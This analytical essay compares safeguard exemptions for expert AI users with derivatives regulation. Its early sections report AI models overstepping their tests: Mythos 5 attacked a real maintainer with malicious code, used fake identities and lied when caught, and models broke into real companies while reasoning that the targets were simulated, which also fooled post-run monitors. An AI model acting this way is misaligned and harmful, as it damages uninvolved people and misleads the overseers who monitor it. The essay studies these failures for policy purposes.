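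In 10 of the 122 runs, a model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 did this in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35.

The most serious run involved an open-source project whose maintainer had no connection with the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called this an honest mistake, pretended to correct it and tried to add the malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainer refused the code, and the model continued until it used up its text allowance.

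The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut everything down within about an hour.

The test was unfair in some ways. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, and XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden part of the simulated network in 7 of 10 such runs. The institute also had not told the models to avoid deceiving real people, because it had not thought that necessary. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

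Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) points out that the institute had disabled safeguards that protect general releases such as Fable 5. The users to worry about here are the defenders Anthropic had invited to use Mythos 5, rather than Fable's users, because Anthropic had lifted the cyber safeguards for those defenders too. Their circumstances still differed from the institute's, because most defensive work doesn't involve telling a model to break into something by any route it can find, though penetration testing does.

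### Why the model carried on

During the test, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated characters. If it had good reason to think so, the remedy would be to give models better information. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident with simulated responses in place of the internet.

On a long task, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model resume the task and, separately, asked it directly about the situation.

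With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with 16 edits, it still attacked every time the researchers let it resume. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 trials and attacked in the other 3. A plain prohibition worked much better than evidence, but not well enough for a user who plans to leave the model unattended.

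Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although plenty of human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they have only indirect evidence because they lack access to the training.

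Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Anthropic's Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would hurt real people.

The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to measure how often models would attack someone outside the exercise. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

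| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

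GPT-5.5 never got as far as an attack, but its reasoning suggests that it might have if the attack had been easier. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its output correctly described the results as fabricated, and a model may behave differently when its actions could hurt someone. It was still acting outside its instructions, and UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that it did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

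The sharp fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is encouraging for anyone in an access programme, which now supplies the later models. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the fall, but the institute can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it would act as its developers intended. The newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. A penetration tester's ordinary work is quite similar to these tests, so a model might well behave as well there, but that possibility isn't a good enough reason to lift safeguards.

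### The incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July

Two days after AISI's staff stopped their test, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reports the results of a search through 141,006 of its own test runs. It describes three cases in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. An outside firm had built the exercises. Because of a misunderstanding between that firm and Anthropic, the models had internet access although their instructions said they had none.

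| Model | What it did | Who was affected | When the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four runs | The company, whose database held several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Put malicious software in a public code library for about an hour | 15 systems that installed it, including a security company's | Argued itself back into believing in a simulation |
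| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The company | Stopped |

The security company is a good example of an outsider because it had never agreed to take part in an Anthropic test, and Mythos 5 had no information that it existed. The company's software routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Installing the package gave Mythos 5 the company's login details, which Mythos 5 used to get further into the company's systems.

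At first Anthropic thought these were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In September it withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs, and now found biased reasoning and recklessness. When its researchers showed Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the task, the model was much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The research model's decision to stop also looked less impressive, because it carried on attacking in most reruns. Opus 4.7 did better than it had first appeared to, because it attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

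Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It maintains that the models never pursued goals of their own, and that this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Both points are reasonable, but the programmes for security professionals exist to let approved users tell Claude to carry out authorised cyberattacks.

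### What the missing safeguards would have caught

Anthropic tested its safeguards against the three July incidents and found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all of them. Security professionals apply to have these classifiers relaxed, and the usual reason for doing so is that the classifiers can't distinguish defenders from attackers. But they also stop a model from taking harmful actions that a defender didn't ask for, and the defender's good character doesn't replace that protection.

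A separate filter that Anthropic uses in its coding product to block dangerous autonomous actions would have stopped two of the three incidents, and new monitors that watch a model while it works reliably caught this kind of behaviour. An access programme could keep such monitors on while relaxing the classifiers that judge the user's request, because the monitors can be set to flag the model only when it acts on systems the customer doesn't own.

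Reviewing the records afterwards worked less well. Anthropic tried monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's conclusion that everything was simulated. The customer-held logs described earlier could fail the same way, because they rely on software to raise the first alert. If the software accepts a model's explanation for its actions, the customer's staff will have no alert to review.

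The July incidents also show that victims may learn of a break-in only if the AI company keeps records. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic knew about the break-ins only because it had stored the transcripts of its tests. If the same thing happened with a customer on plain zero retention, the AI company would have nothing to search, and the victims might never find out. Even the 30-day rule might not be enough, because the earliest incident dated from April and came to light in late July, when a customer's records would normally have been gone for weeks.

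### Flaws found and fixed

Keeping safeguards in place for expert users also harms outsiders, who consent to neither this harm nor an attack. For example, patients are at risk when their hospital runs software with a flaw that a defender would have found with a less restricted AI tool.

When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. More than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed. Finding a flaw protects nobody until it is repaired, and a list of unrepaired flaws is dangerous if it leaks. Mozilla's repair of 271 flaws in Firefox is therefore better evidence of benefit than any count of discoveries. Evidence of how many of those flaws attackers would have found by themselves, and when, would be better still. If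 attackers were a few months behind, defenders gained a few months, which is valuable but less so than a permanent advantage.

Expertise matters more for this benefit than for most of the dangers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, ended the project's bug bounty in January 2026 after people flooded it with worthless AI-generated reports. A few months earlier, an experienced researcher, Joshua Rogers, had sent him a long list of possible problems he had found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. Maintainers like Stenberg are outsiders too, and a skilled user spares them hours of reading about flaws that don't exist.

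A volunteer who repairs a widely used software library protects people who have never heard of it, but often can't afford the best models. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) committed $10 million in credits to such work, with the first grants going to firms that specialise in finding flaws or securing shared software. The announcement also listed Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and other large companies as participants in OpenAI's access programme. It gave no figures for flaws repaired, which would best measure what the programme does for outsiders.

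### Research that arrives late

Blocking biology requests can delay treatments. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it published results showing what some blocked researchers would miss. Its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong drug candidates. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos-class models to those from the company's previous best models about 80% of the time.

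These are a seller's results from its own laboratory, and a candidate is still far from being a drug. Making one step ten times faster also shortens the whole process by much less than that. If design takes one year of a ten-year project, doing it ten times faster saves about eleven months, because the clinical trials take as long as before. If the drug eventually saves 1,000 people a year, having it eleven months sooner would save about 900 more lives.

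That calculation exaggerates the harm done by the classifier, since a blocked researcher still gets an answer from a model that is only somewhat weaker, and may also qualify for an access programme or use specialised software. But the classifier still harms patients, even though nobody can identify them and they will never learn that a blocked request contributed to their wait.

The benefits and dangers differ more in biology than in cybersecurity. Defenders can patch a security flaw within days of its discovery, and an attacker's knowledge of it then loses most of its value. There is usually no comparable fix for a dangerous virus, and vaccines take months at best. This supports the companies' decision to open biology access more slowly, but a trusted cancer laboratory still has to wait with everyone else.

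### Where the comparison with derivatives breaks down

In the derivatives market, self-interest gave outsiders some protection, because a dealer that kept itself solvent also protected its lenders. The case for exempting sophisticated parties depended on this protection, although it failed when dealers misjudged the risk or left part of it to others. An AI user has no such stake in the safety of strangers. For example, when Mythos 5 attacked the open-source project, AISI's own systems were not in danger.

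The law supplies some of the missing incentive. If a security firm's model breaks into the wrong network, the network's owner can sue, and the firm can also lose its clients. But the owner can sue only if it knows who was responsible. Losses from derivatives pass through contracts that name the parties and set out what they owe, so a regulator with the right records can trace the losses. Only Anthropic's own logs connected it to the 15 systems that installed the malicious package. None of the systems' owners could have asked for collateral beforehand, as AIG's banks could, or charged more for the risk.

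Harm from AI can also be harder to compensate than losses on derivatives, though the difference is easy to exaggerate. Money can make up for most losses on a swap, but not fully for the jobs and homes people lose in a financial crisis. It can also make up for many cyberattacks, whose victims mainly have to replace passwords, restore files and pay specialists. But private medical records can't be made private again once a thief has published them, and nobody can compensate the dead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately when it considers what a misaligned model might do. An access programme should do the same, because an applicant's wealth or insurance can help with reversible harm but is almost no use against irreversible harm, which can only be prevented.

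The last difference is that users have less control over an AI model than over a swap. The formula that Procter & Gamble signed in 1993 was hard to understand, but it was fixed, so an expert could have calculated every possible payment. An AI model can find new ways to reach its goal. The staff at AISI understood such models far better than most customers ever will, but none of them could have worked out in advance what Mythos 5 would do over several days.

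The institute's skill still helped, because its security team recognised the strange traffic, stopped the runs quickly and told the people affected. Skill helped more with containing the model than with predicting its behaviour, which suggests asking applicants for containment controls instead. UK AISI concluded that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Anthropic already requires limits on outbound network traffic for its Red Team tier, the sort of control the July test lacked. It requires only basic account security at the Defense tier, even though an independent researcher there might leave Mythos running overnight with nobody watching the traffic.

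## When many exempt businesses depend on the same models

Each of the July 2026 incidents began with a single test, whereas systemic risk in the strict sense requires one fault to disable many firms at once. An AI company that approves customers one at a time can easily overlook this risk, because an exemption that is safe for one bank may be unsafe if granted to forty banks that use the same model.

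### Few dealers and few suppliers

The swaps market depends on a small number of dealers. In the first quarter of 2026, 1,192 US banks reported trading or derivatives activity, but four of them accounted for 79.1% of the notional amount, according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank supervisor. Their share of net credit exposure, which is closer to a measure of risk, was 65.6%.

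The market for frontier models looks about as concentrated, though the evidence is worse. For its *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), Cambridge Judge Business School asked financial firms which suppliers they use. SaaStr reports a survey of about 500 respondents from various industries, and The Decoder reports a survey of 100 large companies by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. AIgazine gives 2025 figures from another venture capital firm, Menlo Ventures.

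| Source | What the figures measure | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Judge Business School | Financial firms that use the supplier | 76% | 57% | 35% |
| SaaStr | Businesses that use the supplier and plan to continue | 56% | 40% | 48% |
| The Decoder | Expected share of spending on models in 2026 | 53% | 18% | 18% |
| AIgazine | Share of business use in 2025 | 27% | 21% | 40% |

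The last two rows show different companies in the lead. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and Menlo Ventures in Anthropic, so neither is an ideal judge. But both put the three companies' combined market share at just under 90%.

The first two rows add up to more than 100% because many firms use several suppliers. The average financial firm in the Cambridge survey uses about 1.7 of these three suppliers. Having more than one gives a firm some protection, but less if it uses one for coding and another for customer service and has never tried to swap them. The models also run on shared infrastructure, and the three largest cloud companies serve more than 80% of the financial firms surveyed.

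A failed AI supplier does less direct damage than a failed dealer. It owes its customers a service and usually little money, and a well-prepared bank can send its requests to another supplier within hours.

### When a supplier stops working

Outages of AI services are common, but there is little research on their economic effects. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, cites a working paper on the subject in its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The paper found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in share trading volume, in the variability of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors rely on ChatGPT for its absence to be visible in the market, but it isn't evidence that an outage has endangered anyone.

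Competing suppliers can also fail at the same time. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. A firm that kept Claude as its backup for ChatGPT would have lost access to both.

The US government's order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 caused the longest interruption of a frontier model. Few firms can have depended on the two models, which had been on sale for three days, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. A similar order against a model that thousands of firms had built into their daily work would be far more disruptive.

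In July 2024 a faulty update to ordinary security software from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which shows how large a shared failure can be. Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* reports that Canadian regulators use this outage, which cost about $5.4 billion, as a case study in dependence on a few suppliers. Many of the victims were banks, airlines and hospitals that had large IT departments and had bought the software to make themselves safer.

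Switching to another supplier is also harder when everyone does it at once, so a bank's sensible contingency plan can fail because every other bank has the same plan. Suppose OpenAI handles 53% of business traffic and Google and Anthropic 18% each, in line with the expected spending shares. If OpenAI's service failed and its customers split evenly between the other two, each would face about two and a half times its normal load. Lehman's clients had a similar problem when they all needed replacement contracts in the same week.

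### The same mistake in many places

An outage is obvious, but many firms can make the same mistake for months before anyone notices. This is easy to explain when they all use one model, so researchers have concentrated on whether *different* models also make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the paper counted how often a pair picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. Random guesses among the three wrong options would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. In a second dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% for random guessing. Pairs of more accurate models matched more often, even when they came from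 different companies.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, however. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same data, adjusting for the difficulty of each question. Much of the extra agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) But the adjustment may remove too much, because it infers difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same weakness, the method will treat the affected questions as hard. When the paper analysed only OpenAI's models, they seemed almost uncorrelated with one another, and the correlation among them appeared only after the paper added other companies' models.

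Which explanation is right doesn't matter much for systemic risk. If ten banks wrongly refuse the same borrowers, the harm to those borrowers is the same even if the cause was that their applications were hard to assess. The explanation matters more when comparing AI with people, since the banks' loan officers might have made the same mistakes on applications that were hard for everyone.

In a more recent study of newer models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. They measured how much pairs of models agreed on wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible. Pairs whose writing had the most similar underlying patterns scored 0.167, and the least similar pairs scored 0.086. The chance level accounts for some wrong options being more tempting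 than others, but not for models failing together on hard questions. A firm that wants a real backup should therefore compare how its two models behave rather than rely on their different brand names. But Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a whole system more reliable.

Models also often make the same mistakes on professional questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A lawyer who checks one model's answer against several others may therefore become more confident in a mistake.

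Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when none of them has made a mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports some of the most striking figures, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But two perfect forecasters would have perfectly correlated errors, because if both give an event a 70% chance, both will be off by 30 points if it happens and by 70 if it doesn't.

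Shared errors may harm people who are not customers of the AI company. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a language model picked at random, around 20% got none, although some of them may have been unsuitable. If all 20 used one model and the same ranking, they would interview the same people and turn away the other 75%.

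### Ten banks and one model

Suppose ten banks use AI to screen payments, and each has a 2% chance this year of a serious failure caused by its model. Let *r* be the correlation between any two banks' failures. In the simplest version, all the banks share one fate with probability *r* and are otherwise independent. The chance that all ten fail is then:

*r* × 0.02 + (1 − *r*) × 0.02¹⁰

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough guide to realistic values of *r*. In its tests of small models on questions with one right and one wrong answer, errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At a correlation of 0.68, ten copies carry about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters.

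| Arrangement | *r* | All ten banks fail | At least one bank fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent systems | 0 | About 1 in 100 quadrillion | 18.3% |
| Different models | 0.40 | 0.8% | 11.8% |
| Copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| Complete dependence | 1 | 2% | 2% |

Each bank's own risk is 2% in every row, so a risk manager who thinks only about her own bank has no reason to prefer the first row to the last. Similarly, a buyer of credit protection did not bear the harm its contract did to earlier buyers. Outsiders do have a reason to prefer the first row, because if one bank's payments stop, its customers can usually get by with the help of the other nine, but not if all ten stop.

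Sharing a model also makes years without any failure more common. They make up 98% of years with complete dependence, compared with about 82% with independent systems. Ten banks could use the same model for a decade and reasonably conclude from their own records that it was safe.

Sharing can still be better if the shared model is good enough. Suppose it cuts each of ten banks' yearly risk of failure from 2% to 0.5%, but the banks now fail only together. The expected number of failures falls from 0.2 a year to 0.05. The shared model is then worse for society only if ten failures at once do more than four times as much damage as ten separate ones. That seems quite possible for a payment system but is hard to imagine for software that drafts marketing emails.

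These values of *r* are probably too high for real banks, which have different staff, data and procedures around the model. Begin and colleagues also chose questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, which may have raised the correlation. But even an *r* of 0.05 would give a 1 in 1,000 chance that all ten banks fail in the same year, which is far higher than if their systems were independent.

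### One break-in and many customers

In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat product for sales teams. They used the tokens to take data from the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations, including several security companies. The AI did not malfunction, and a similar theft from any widely connected product could have had the same result. But AI products are especially attractive targets because customers connect them to many other systems.

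A frontier model gives attackers a second way to reach many customers. They can reuse an attack that worked on one customer, without breaking into the supplier. If hostile instructions hidden in a document make one bank's model send out confidential data, the same document may work on every bank that uses that model in a similar way. The attack won't work everywhere, because customers differ in what they allow a model to do, but trying it on another customer takes almost no effort.

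### What financial authorities have observed

Financial authorities have described these dangers in some detail but have mostly not seen them happen. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board found that financial firms were adopting generative AI cautiously, with "apparently limited use for critical functions". It warned that growing use could create critical dependencies on a few suppliers. The International Monetary Fund had raised the same concern a year earlier, though it also expected AI to improve risk management.

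The Bank of England reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), its deputy governor for financial stability told Parliament that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". The Bank was working on simulations to find out when AI trading agents might all move in the same direction.

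In August Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (2026), wrote to finance ministers about the cyber risk from frontier models. He also asked financial firms to make sure that their critical suppliers could withstand disruption. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI agents at different institutions could amplify market swings and shortages of cash by responding to similar information.

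None of these authorities describes a systemic failure that has already occurred, but they admit that they might not notice one developing. The Financial Stability Board surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions and found that few collect data on whether AI makes firms behave alike. Most know more about which firms use AI than about what would happen if that AI failed.

A British law could help by letting regulators directly oversee companies whose failure would threaten the financial system, once the Treasury designates them as critical third parties. The detailed rules were ready in November 2024, but by April 2026 the Treasury had not designated any companies. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the chair of a parliamentary committee said the powers were going unused "while we remain vulnerable", and that a minister expected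 the first decisions before the end of the year.

### What the exemption itself adds

Most of this risk would exist even if AI companies exempted nobody. A bank that accepted all of Anthropic's standard terms would still lose service in an outage. An exemption adds systemic risk only if the requirement it lifts would have revealed a shared fault or limited the damage.

| Shared fault | Lifted requirement that could have helped | Risk added by the exemption |
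|---|---|---|
| Outage at a supplier | None | None directly |
| Same wrong credit or hiring decision | None, since misuse monitoring doesn't look for ordinary errors | Very little |
| Same wrong medical advice | Official review of the software before sale | Some, at every hospital that uses it |
| Same harmful action by a model doing security work | Cyber classifiers | Some, at every firm with relaxed access |
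| Attack spread across many customers | Retention of prompts by the supplier | Potentially large |

The third row covers the American exclusion for clinical software. If 500 hospitals use an excluded product that has a fault, each relies on its own clinicians to catch it, though one competent review before sale might have caught it for all of them.

The danger in the last row is that no single customer has enough evidence to recognize an attack. Suppose an attacker with stolen logins tries 300 variations of a prompt, three at each of 100 companies. Each company sees only three odd requests, which its staff may well ignore. A supplier that keeps everyone's prompts can see that all 300 are related, but under plain zero retention nobody has the full set.

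Customer-held logs may preserve only part of this view. Anthropic says effective detection has to connect data "across time and accounts", and its software can do that within one customer's logs. But only that customer sees the software's warnings, and Anthropic's announcement does not mention comparing logs between customers. If Anthropic discovers a new attack some other way, it can presumably update the detection software for everyone. It is less clear how it would discover an attack visible only across several customers' logs.

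OpenAI's design should do somewhat better here, because OpenAI receives the safety signals, though not the prompts behind them. If 100 customers produced the same kind of signal in one week, OpenAI could notice the coincidence, but it could not check whether the prompts were related. Three attempts per customer might also be too few to trigger any signal.

Exemptions can also change how concentrated the market is. Anthropic consulted every US bank that international regulators class as systemically important, a group that includes the country's main derivatives dealers. Relaxing the retention rule makes it easier for all of them to adopt the same model. But keeping the rule might have pushed them towards OpenAI, which had promised to keep offering zero retention and is already used by more financial firms. The exemption could therefore lead the banks to use a wider range of suppliers, and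 it is too early to tell which effect is larger.

### The controls that regulated firms already have

Large banks have their own safeguards against much of this risk, and these would remain if a supplier removed one of its checks. They already test their models, limit what automated systems may do and keep people in charge of unusual payments. Supervisors permanently assign examiners to the largest American banks, and the Bank of England's 2023 principles for managing model risk cover AI. British banks and regulators have also written scenarios for cyberattacks that use AI, so that firms can practise their response.

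Banks could also compare warnings with one another. Anthropic designed its customer-held logs with help from the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. If those banks shared what their logs showed, they could recover some of the view across customers without giving Anthropic any prompts. But they would have to agree to share, and each would have to admit its incidents to competitors.

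The weakness of this defence is that supervisors and risk managers mostly examine one firm at a time. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* accepts that firms' own controls and ordinary supervision can reduce the risks from AI, but warns that common weaknesses in widely used models could still have systemic consequences. In the ten-bank example, an examiner at any one bank would find the same 2% risk whether or not the others used the same model. Comparing the banks might even mislead the examiner, because a mistake that all ten make would look like normal practice.

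The defence also covers only some of the exempt customers. Anthropic developed customer-held logs for retailers, manufacturers and law firms as well as banks, and retailers have no resident examiners to ask what they would do if their model failed.

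## What replaced the blanket exemption, and what a conditional one for AI would need

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 repealed the main swap exclusions of the 2000 Act. Sophisticated parties can still trade swaps privately, while everyone else still has to use an exchange. But sophisticated status now exempts a firm from much less, because it only gives access to the private market, and most of the rules apply there too.

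### The new duties

One party to every swap must report it to a swap data repository, a database that regulators can search. Traders must clear the standard swaps that the CFTC designates, and generally must trade them on a regulated platform. Dealers and large financial firms must exchange margin on swaps that don't go through a clearing house. A firm whose dealing exceeds $8 billion in notional amount over a year must register as a swap dealer, hold capital and follow rules on how it treats customers. The rules against fraud and manipulation apply again. The SEC has similar powers over swaps on a single company's shares or debt.

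Public bodies and pension plans get extra protection. A dealer that advises a city must act in the city's best interests, and one that only trades with the city must have reason to believe that the city has a knowledgeable adviser who is independent of the dealer. The adviser can be a city employee, so a treasurer like Robert Citron might have qualified.

### A manufacturer's hedge

Suppose the company with the $10 million loan makes pumps. It wants the five-year swap from the earlier example, and it doesn't want to clear it. eCFR's *Non-financial end-user exception to the clearing requirement*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, sets out what has to happen:

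1. The company checks that it may trade privately at all. Its net worth is above $1 million and it is managing a risk, so it is an eligible contract participant.
2. It checks whether the clearing rule covers the swap. A plain dollar swap of this length belongs to a class that traders must clear, so the company needs the exception.
3. It confirms that it is not a financial entity and that the swap hedges a commercial risk. Interest on an existing loan counts.
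4. The bank reports to the repository that the company is using the exception, and how the company expects to meet its obligations. The options include pledged assets, a guarantee from someone else, or simply the company's own resources. The company can file most of this once a year, and the filing lasts 365 days.
5. If its shares are listed, the company also reports whether a committee of its board has approved the decision not to clear.

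Under eCFR's *End user exception documentation*, the bank must hold documents that give it a reasonable basis for believing that the company qualifies, so the company's word alone is not enough.

Suppose the treasurer also wants to bet on interest rates with another $10 million swap. The company is as sophisticated as before, but the exception doesn't cover speculation.

| Duty | Swap between two banks | Pump-maker's hedge | Pump-maker's bet |
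|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing | Required | Lifted | Required |
| Trading on a regulated platform | Usually required | Lifted | Usually required |
| Margin | Set by the clearing house | Only if the parties agree | Set by the clearing house |
| Report to a repository | Required | Required, with details of the exception | Required |
| Bank's registration and capital | Required | Required | Required |
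| Fraud and manipulation rules | Apply | Apply | Apply |

Manufacturers wanted to avoid margin more than any other duty. If the floating rate drops to 2% after the first year's payment, the company will owe the bank $200,000 a year for four more years, which is worth about $762,000 today. A clearing house would require that sum in cash at once. The interest on the company's loan also falls by $200,000 a year, but that saving arrives over four years, too late to meet the margin call. In 2015 Congress exempted hedgers like this one by statute from posting margin on uncleared swaps.

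The exception leaves some risk in place. If rates rise and the bank fails, the manufacturer still loses its $693,000, and its suppliers may still go unpaid. Congress accepted this partly because the other party to the trade is normally a dealer with capital and a supervisor. The manufacturer can be excused from some rules because the bank must still follow them.

### Clearing, reporting and cost since 2010

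Clearing had passed a severe test before Congress made it compulsory. When Lehman failed in 2008, the London clearing house LCH was guaranteeing about $9 trillion of Lehman's interest-rate swaps. LCH closed them out using only the margin Lehman had posted.

In the United States, clearing houses cleared 87.9% of interest-rate derivatives traded in the first half of 2026, by notional amount, and 80.2% of credit derivatives based on an index, according to ISDA's *SwapsInfo First Half of 2026 and the Second Quarter of 2026 Review* (2026). In the second quarter, the share was 95.9% for plain fixed-for-floating swaps but only 16.3% for less standard interest-rate products. AIG's swaps on mortgage securities would probably have been uncleared, and margin matters more for uncleared derivatives. Leading firms held $1.6 trillion of collateral against uncleared derivatives at the end of 2025. ISDA counts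 $524.7 billion of that as initial margin, which AIG had generally not posted.

Foreign exchange is the largest gap. In 2012 the Treasury exempted most currency forwards and swaps from clearing and margin, though not from reporting. According to BIS's *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025* (2025), currency derivatives had a notional amount of $155 trillion, including $100 trillion in forwards and swaps due within a year.

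The share of swaps that firms report is harder to measure, because unreported swaps don't appear in the data. The quality of the reports has been poor at times. In 2013 a CFTC commissioner admitted that staff could not find the "London Whale" credit positions, on which JPMorgan had just lost about $6 billion, in their files. Ten years later the agency fined three large banks more than $50 million over reporting failures and related violations. The CFTC can require up to 128 pieces of information about one swap, and the CFTC and SEC's *Joint Request for Comment on Swap and Security-Based Swap Data Reporting* (2026) concedes that complexity may have made the data less accurate.

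End users pay for the reforms indirectly. In *OTC Premia* (2020), Cenedese, Ranaldo and Vasios found that a client pays a higher fixed rate on a swap that isn't cleared, because the dealer passes on the cost of the extra risk. Each extra hundredth of a percentage point costs the pump-maker $1,000 a year. Some of the new rules also made trading cheaper. Benos, Payne and Vasios (2020) estimated that moving swaps onto regulated platforms improved measures of liquidity by 12% to 19%, mainly because dealers had to compete harder. The pump-maker gets little of this benefit directly on its uncleared hedge.

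Exempt users have kept asking for more relief. The House Committee on Agriculture's *Commodity End-User Relief Act* (2015) contained separate provisions for utilities, grain elevators and companies that hedge through a central treasury. One provision concerned the reporting of thinly traded swaps, where rivals can work out what a company is doing even from an anonymous report. The bill passed the House but never became law.

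### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management was a family office that invested Bill Hwang's fortune, and Dodd-Frank itself had excluded family offices from the rules for investment advisers. Archegos used swaps that paid it the gains on a share and charged it the losses. The banks on the other side usually bought the shares as a hedge, so Archegos didn't appear among the companies' large shareholders. By March 2021 it had about $36 billion of its own money and $160 billion of exposure, much of it in a few companies, with matching positions at several banks.

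That was dangerous, as a hypothetical example shows. A client has a $2 billion swap on the same share with each of six banks, and each bank holds 10% margin, or $200 million. A bank that knows only about its own swap may reasonably think it could sell $2 billion of shares before the price fell 10%. But if the client defaults, the six banks will be selling $12 billion of shares in total. If the price drops 40% before they finish, each bank loses $800 million, and its margin covers only a quarter of that.

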